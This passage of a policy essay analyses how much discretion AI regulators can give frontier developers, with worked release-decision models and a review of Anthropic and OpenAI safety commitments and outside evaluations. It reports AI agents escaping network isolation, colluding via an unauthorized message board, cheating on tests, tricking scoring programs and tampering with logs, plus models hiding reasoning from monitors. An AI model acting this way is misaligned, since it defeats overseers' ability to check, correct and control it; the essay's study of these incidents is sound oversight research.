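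The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him once Democrats control both chambers in January.

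The states have made some provision for federal rules. New York can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole law only if they require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

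## How far do AI developers' aims depart from the public's?

If the state laws leave AI developers with nearly full discretion, the results depend on what the developers want. Nobody can directly observe a company's bias on a scale of permissiveness, so it is easier to ask how much of the possible harm the company takes into account when it decides whether to release a model.

### A release decision in numbers

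The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. A developer can release a model or keep it in-house. Release brings a benefit of 1 but may lead to a catastrophe with a harm of 100. Only the developer knows the probability of catastrophe, which the regulator considers equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

The expected harm is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, so the public gains from a release if that probability is below 1%. A developer that receives the whole benefit but counts only 80% of the harm will release at any probability below 1.25%, which covers a quarter of the models it might have. The released models have an average probability of catastrophe of 0.625%, so each gives the public an average net gain of 0.375. Discretion is worth a quarter of that, or 0.094. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

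| Share of the harm the developer counts | Releases if the probability is below | Share of models released | Average value of discretion to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% | 0.100 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 25% | 0.094 |
| 50% | 2% | 40% | 0 |
| 25% | 4% | 80% | −0.800 |
| 20% or less | 5% | 100% | −1.500 |

The best fixed rule here is a ban, which gives the public a payoff of 0. Letting the developer decide is better for the public only if the developer counts more than half of the harm in its decision. At exactly half, the models it releases have an average 1% probability of causing harm, so the public's gains from the safer models cancel its losses from the rest.

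A regulator loses far more by trusting the wrong developer than it gains by trusting the right one. If it thinks a developer takes either 80% or 25% of the harm into account, it should prefer the ban unless it is about 90% sure the figure is 80%.

The developer would still have to count more than half of the harm if the harm were 1,000, but that limit depends on the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely. If higher probabilities were more common, in proportion to their size, the developer would have to count more than two-thirds of the harm. If the probability could never exceed 1.5%, even releasing everything would be better than a ban.

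A developer may receive only half of the benefit from its product, because customers often pay less for it than it is worth to them. If the developer also counts only half of the harm, it will make the same decisions as the public would. Its bias may therefore be smaller than its share of the harm alone suggests.

### Harm that exceeds what the company owns

Courts could in principle make a developer count all the harm by making it pay for all of it, but a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986. A party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might do has too little reason to take care and too much reason to take part in risky activities. In the example, a developer with assets of 25 has a financial reason to count at most 25% of the harm, even if a court would certainly find it liable.

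This problem is more serious for larger catastrophes. The state laws' definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of property damage, which the largest developers could pay. But a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm if each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use. Even if it lost everything, a developer worth $500 billion would bear only 5% of that harm.

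Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to keep existing liability rules. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he argues that a company should still pay for harm caused by its own negligence even if it has complied with every AI rule. This would make developers take into account more of the harm from accidents their companies could survive, but a much smaller share of the harm from a pandemic.

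### What rivals add

A developer that holds its model back may lose business to a competitor. Suppose a developer that counts 80% of the harm would lose 2 by waiting. This isn't a loss to the public, because the competitor gains what the developer loses. But it raises the developer's value of releasing from 1 to 3, so the developer releases at any probability below 3.75%. The value of discretion falls from 0.094 to −0.66, about the same as for a developer without rivals that counts only 27% of the harm. A loss of 0.6 from waiting is enough to make discretion worthless.

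Competition also gives developers a more respectable argument for releasing a model. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one, holding back may prevent little harm. If half of the harm would happen anyway, the public would also want a release at any probability of harm below 2%, and a developer that used this threshold would not be biased. But if the regulator can restrain the rival too, that harm is no longer inevitable and the argument fails.

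Two developers, A and B, can each follow this reasoning and reach a result neither wants. Suppose each has a model with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, and each counts the expected harm from both developers' releases. A release earns its developer 1 and adds 1.5 of expected harm. A developer that releases alone also takes 1 in business from the other. The table gives A's result, then B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
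|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.5, 0.5 |
| A releases | 0.5, −2.5 | −2, −2 |

Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and better for B whatever A does. Both therefore release and get −2, although both would get 0 if neither released. Each would welcome a rule that stopped them both, even though neither would stop alone.

### Reputation and conviction

Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to prevent harm that no court would make it pay for. For example, customers may leave a company whose AI agents break into other firms' systems. But like liability, reputation affects shareholders through the value of the company, and they can't lose more than that value. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to prevent incidents it would survive, but adds little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

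For the largest harms, then, much depends on what a company's leaders and staff care about. Staff can press a company to be careful by choosing where to work. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi worries that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how important the practice is.

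Founders' convictions can also increase the bias. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This belief gives people a public-spirited reason to keep up with their rivals. In the example, a developer that counts all the harm but thinks its lead is worth an extra 1 to the world will release at any probability below 2%. Giving that developer discretion is then worth nothing to a public that doesn't share its belief.

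Pressure from shareholders may weaken a developer's commitment to safety over time. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, but its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Investors who bought after reading that warning have less reason to complain, but they can still press the company to move faster.

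### Optimism has the same effect

A developer might count all the harm but think catastrophe is half as likely as it really is. It would then release at a true probability of up to 2%, as would a developer that judges the risk correctly but counts only half the harm. The two errors multiply, so a developer that counts 80% of the harm and halves the probability behaves as if it counted 40%, and discretion is worth −0.125. Company routines that lose warning signs would have the same effect as underestimating the probability.

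A small error matters much less. If an AI developer that counted all the harm understated its risk by 22% to 29%, as German banks did when their capital requirements depended on their own estimates, discretion would still be worth 0.083 to 0.092. But banks had long records of defaults to learn from, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Experts disagree by much more than 29%. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) mentions that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's threats to humanity, while two other Turing Award winners, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, have dismissed such concerns as overblown. People who think the risk is low are probably also more willing to build the technology.

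Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that is more optimistic than society about the risk of harm. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would solve the problem if it agreed with society about the risk. Because it expects less harm than society does, it expects to pay too little and still releases too much. A charge set in advance could correct for this, but it would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so all developers would claim to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator control the release directly, by setting the size of a trial and then approving the AI model or ordering its withdrawal. This assumes that a model can be withdrawn and that the regulator learns what the trial revealed.

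Optimism is more dangerous when there are several developers. Suppose five companies each have a model with a true risk of 1.5%, and each company is equally likely to estimate that risk at 0.75% or 2.25%, so the estimates are right on average. Each company releases its model only if its estimate is below 1%. Any one company then has a 50% chance of releasing, but if the five estimates are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one company releases.

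### Commitments the developers changed

Developers' documents give some evidence of how they weigh these pressures. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

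Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a collective action problem like the one in the table for A and B. An Anthropic executive told *Time*, in a remark reported by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

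In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds two reasons that have less to do with rivals. A company may be unable to achieve some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable governments. The capability thresholds also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was inconclusive too, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, as a developer that counts most of the harm would.

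The new policy retains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match their precautions or delay. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait mainly in situations where waiting would lose it little ground to less careful rivals, and it decides whether those situations have arisen. As a safeguard, the board and a separate trust must explicitly approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

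Critics took the change as a broken promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic replies that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it didn't drop the pledge to get out of a particular pause. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic removed this one before that happened. It issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

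OpenAI has kept a similar freedom. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". These conditions would prevent a simple race to the lowest standard if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

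### Pauses and a withheld model

The two companies' conduct later in 2026 reflects better on them. On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases.

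OpenAI has accepted other burdens. Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, although this obliged it to add stronger safeguards. A developer that wanted only to release quickly would have had a reason to rate the model just below the threshold. OpenAI still launched another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, but only for a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

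Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Mynavi News adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

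Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also kept launching products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because the company had already mentioned it in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

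Even a genuine delay doesn't show how much of the harm a developer counts. In the example, a developer that withholds a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe must be counting more than half of the harm, but with a 5% chance it could be counting only a little over a fifth. Outsiders don't know the probability, so they can't distinguish a careful developer from a less careful one with a riskier model. Evaluators placed inside the company, such as those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may eventually help.

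Self-interest could also explain some of these decisions. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Better security against theft of a model's weights protects both the public and the developer's most valuable property.

Overall, the record seems to fit developers that give weight to much of the harm to the public but lose a lot if they delay and their rivals don't. Both companies accepted delays of weeks, and OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold. But both have kept the right to relax their precautions if rivals are less careful. This suggests that a developer's bias changes with its competitive position, much as a bank's changed with its capital. A regulator that judged a developer by how it behaved when comfortably ahead could therefore trust it too much.

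### What the calls to slow down together imply

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation. As Mynavi News summarizes them, developers would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. The authorities could block models that pose unacceptable risks or fail safety standards matched to their capabilities. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

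One proposal gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training a frontier model before using it for research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait about 60 to 90 days. If those figures reflect his real preferences, Anthropic will wait only between a sixth and a quarter as long by itself as it would if its rivals had to wait too. The comparison is loose, because the company calls its 14 days a first step, and people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get.

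A developer in A's position would ask for this kind of rule. A leading company that wanted to protect its lead might ask for it too, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. But a waiting period would not protect a lead well, because it delays the leader at least as much as its rivals. Compulsory audits would protect it better, because smaller companies can less easily afford them.

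Companies can also gain from regulation without harming their competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a firm that adapts its AI for a particular use. Well-chosen minimum standards for both companies can leave them better off, because each can rely on the other's investment in safety. A weak standard for the adapting firm alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer then leaves the safety work to that firm. The model doesn't include rival developers, but it too shows that companies can benefit from a commitment that neither can make alone.

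A common rule would remove only the part of the bias that comes from competition. In the example, a developer that counts 80% of the harm would return from −0.66 to 0.094, so the regulator could give it discretion again. A developer that counts only 25% because it couldn't pay for the rest would still be at −0.8, and the rule wouldn't make an optimistic developer less optimistic.

An American law would also leave foreign competition in place. Amodei says US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, the waits for two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. US developers would then have the same reason to hurry as before.

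## How much of what an AI developer knows can outsiders check?

A developer's bias seems to grow when its rivals catch up, so a regulator can't safely rely on the developer's word alone. How much discretion the regulator can grant therefore depends on which of the developer's claims outsiders can check.

Some of a developer's safety claims are about recorded facts, such as whether staff ran a test or switched on a monitor before release. Outsiders can check these against logs. Other claims are about a model's scores under a stated protocol, which an outsider with access to the model can try to reproduce. The rest are judgements, for instance that the overall risk is low. These combine facts and scores with assumptions about things nobody has observed, so an outsider can question the reasoning but can't check the conclusion against a record.

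All three appear in an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. Training records could confirm that OpenAI did not do this. METR also measured the length of tasks the model could complete. It judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

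Even a fact on record is useful only to someone who can find and understand it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that disclosure rules need agencies with enough technical expertise to identify and verify the relevant information.

### Why the scores are uncertain

METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR treats cheating attempts.

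| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these numbers robust. Whether cheating should count as failure depends partly on what the score is used for. A customer who wants working software has no use for a model that steals the answers, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks might see the theft as evidence of ability. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could get different scores from the same model.

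A test score also needs a baseline. Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic and received alarming answers. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Their comparison is of little use for judging today's much more capable models, but it shows that a test can measure what a model reveals without measuring how much the model adds to the danger.

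Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in the same report that the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can affect the result.

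Rare failures are also hard to rule out because doing so takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in some dangerous way in fewer than 1% of uses, a developer would need about 300 independent runs without a failure. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million such runs, all of which would have to resemble real use. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that someone is testing them.

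METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where concealment might show, but OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

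### When the developer does not know either

The standard delegation model assumes that the firm knows the state exactly, but AI developers often don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. If a regulator had asked about the model's safety a few weeks earlier, even an honest answer would have left those failures out.

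Suppose that, in the uniform model, the developer's tests remove only half of the initial variance, leaving 1/24, or 0.042. With full discretion, the developer adds its bias b to its best estimate of the state, so the regulator's loss is b² + 0.042. Under the fixed rule, the loss is still 0.083. Full discretion is therefore better only if the bias is below about 0.20, compared with 0.29 for a developer that knows the state.

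The developer's own ignorance also limits what an outsider can achieve by checking. If the regulator could read every file the developer has and then decide for itself, it would eliminate the effect of the bias but would still lose 0.042. Reducing that loss would require someone to invent better tests.

Some designs for regulation depend on the developer knowing how safe its model is. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a service only from outside, with a limited number of samples. It proposes a licence whose value depends on the test result. Suppose a developer pays a fee of 1 and may then earn 3 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. A developer with an unsafe model that has a 20% chance of passing expects to earn 0.6, which is less than the fee, so it stays out of the market. A developer with a safe model that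 has an 80% chance expects 2.4 and applies. But a developer that thinks its model is equally likely to be either kind expects 1.5, so it also applies, even though there is a 50% chance that its model is unsafe.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant developers only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is itself non-compliant. Formally, the non-compliant distributions of test evidence must form a closed, convex set. Checklists usually violate this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of requests for help with weapons and more than 85% of those for help with hacking. One model refuses 100% of the first and 80% of the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability refuses 90% of both kinds and passes, although it has improved neither model.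 A test strict enough to fail this mixture also excludes a developer whose single model refuses 90% of both, because their results look the same.

The theorem assumes that a requirement must work for every possible distribution of results, and the paper's experiments concern fairness and misleading patterns in data, not catastrophic risk. The result is still relevant because most safety frameworks are checklists.

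### What outsiders have found

Government testers have had access to some models for several years. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American testers found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and the British institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse. A vulnerability is easy to verify once found, because the tester can show the developer the attack.

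Tests of a finished model can't reveal what happened inside the company before the model was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

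METR tried to examine those procedures at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information on how they monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

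The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own information, and each could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving its use. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and says the need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. It says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability. OpenAI had more control over METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. It could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

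The most detailed outside investigation followed the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, and report on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked for days on tricking the scoring program into accepting the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

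This is far more than outsiders had learned from any score, and it came from transcripts, which are recorded facts. But three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had about seven minutes for each agent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

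The researchers also depended on OpenAI for the records. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI originally planned for two days and provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings but say they also did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

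Outsiders can investigate only the incidents they know about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI also admitted to a breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. New York's law will allow 72 hours to report the incidents it covers. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a count that nobody outside the company can easily check.

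The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or, failing that, review the company's investigation. With a complete log, an outsider could at least check how many incidents a developer had found and how quickly it reported them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Both companies said evaluators should have editorial independence.

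Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information. However, readers may need to know a trade secret to judge the risk.

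Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work and is also a business partner of Accenture. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight, over four months | Limits on which staff it may talk to |
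| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks from early December | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

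Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms on money and reporting. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions from the public report. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms don't mention a regulator. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

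Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

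In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out a more serious gap: none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is among the easiest things for an outsider to establish, because much of it is on record. The evaluators will instead spend their limited time on one of the hardest, whether models are trying to deceive anyone.

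Evaluators also need staff to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of them says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make interviews less useful.

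The new agreements let Transluce and Apollo disclose OpenAI's refusals, which is more useful than it looks. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In disclosure theory, silence counts against a firm only if others know that it has the evidence, and they can learn this from a published refusal. In METR's pilot with the four companies, by contrast, a developer that didn't like the questions could have left without anyone outside knowing.

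### What could support discretion

Recorded facts are the best basis for giving a developer discretion. A regulator could let a developer choose how permissive to be, provided it runs certain tests, keeps its monitoring on and reports incidents by a deadline. An inspector could then detect a breach from the records without having to judge how dangerous the model is. But the records have to be trustworthy. Agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, so the developer should keep copies that neither its models nor its staff can alter.

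Measured results can support giving a developer discretion if someone else fixes the test protocol in advance, including how to score cheating, and if the limit is well outside the range of uncertainty in the results. Suppose a rule required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them however METR scored the cheating. If the limit were 50 hours, the best estimate would be below it under one scoring method and above it under the other two, so whoever chose the method would in effect decide whether the stricter safeguards applied.

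Tests are also better at showing danger than safety. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a safeguard that has withstood many attacks may still fail. This is a problem for the cap that Halac and Yared recommend, which has an escape clause that lets a firm exceed it after a check. An AI developer asking to publish a model's weights would need a check that the model is safe, and no current test can rule out rare catastrophes. The regulator could still use tests to tighten the limit for a model that fails them.

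A developer's judgement that the overall risk is low isn't enough reason for a regulator to let it decide. The regulator can ask for the facts and scores behind the judgement and check those, but for the rest it has to trust the developer's motives and competence. An outsider's agreement may add less than it seems to, because the outsider can also depend on information from the developer. For example, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

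## Which mixes of rules and discretion have been proposed for AI?

Most proposals for AI combine fixed requirements with some freedom for the developer. They differ mainly in whether the developer, a public agency, a private verifier or an insurer decides the details.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make the fullest case for starting with discretion. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test every model using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would therefore have regulators start mostly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more rules as good practice emerges.

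One of their examples shows how a rule can become outdated. Developers have taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law that prescribed the first technique would have given developers little reason to try the second, whereas one that set a required level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) would have left them free to switch.

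The proposal rests on seven assumptions, three of which concern the technology and who understands it. The assumption that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast seems as true in 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's staff found failures that its tests had missed, and METR's estimates for a single model ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours.

The assumption that safety practices are immature is now only partly true. Nobody has a reliable test that shows a model is safe, but a law can already require developers to keep logs, monitor their agents and report incidents by a deadline. Schuett and colleagues thought some requirements could be specific rules from the start.

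They also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. That is probably still true of safeguards built into a model, but less clearly true of measurement, where METR and the British government's institute do some of the most useful work. Part of the developers' advantage is their access to models, which a law could give to others.

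Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public's, but find it unclear whether this favours rules or principles. A biased developer can interpret a vague principle in its own favour, or follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Preventing either depends on oversight, and they assume that a regulator can judge a developer's practices more easily than it can write detailed rules. Experience with meat inspection casts doubt on this assumption, because inspectors could tell whether staff followed a plan but not whether the plan was sound.

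The proposed remedies are demanding. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying the system. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Without such oversight, a principle gives the developer almost full discretion. The American state laws have adopted the easier half of the proposal. They require developers to write frameworks but give nobody the job of judging whether the frameworks are good enough.

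### A fixed minimum with freedom above it

A regulator could instead set a minimum level of safeguards now and let developers decide what to add. This spares the regulator from having to understand every model. It only needs to identify some precautions that almost any developer should take, and developers that know of a particular danger can go further.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a demanding version, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high standards, much as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. This kind of minimum applies to results, so it is only as good as the tests. A minimum that applies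 to actions, such as keeping logs or protecting a model's weights from theft, is easier to check but less closely tied to what the public cares about.

A single minimum also does little about the most dangerous models, because the equivalent cap on permissiveness binds only for the safest ones. Tying the minimum to a test works better. In the uniform model with a bias of 0.3, suppose the regulator can test whether the state is above or below 0.5. It can then cap permissiveness at 0.25 for the more dangerous half and 0.75 for the safer half, which reduces its expected loss to 0.021, from 0.054 under the best single cap. If the test puts one model in ten in the wrong half, the regulator should move the caps slightly, and the expected loss is still only about 0.035.

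These figures assume that someone other than the developer controls the test. If the developer can choose an easy test, every model passes and gets the looser cap.

### Licensed private verifiers

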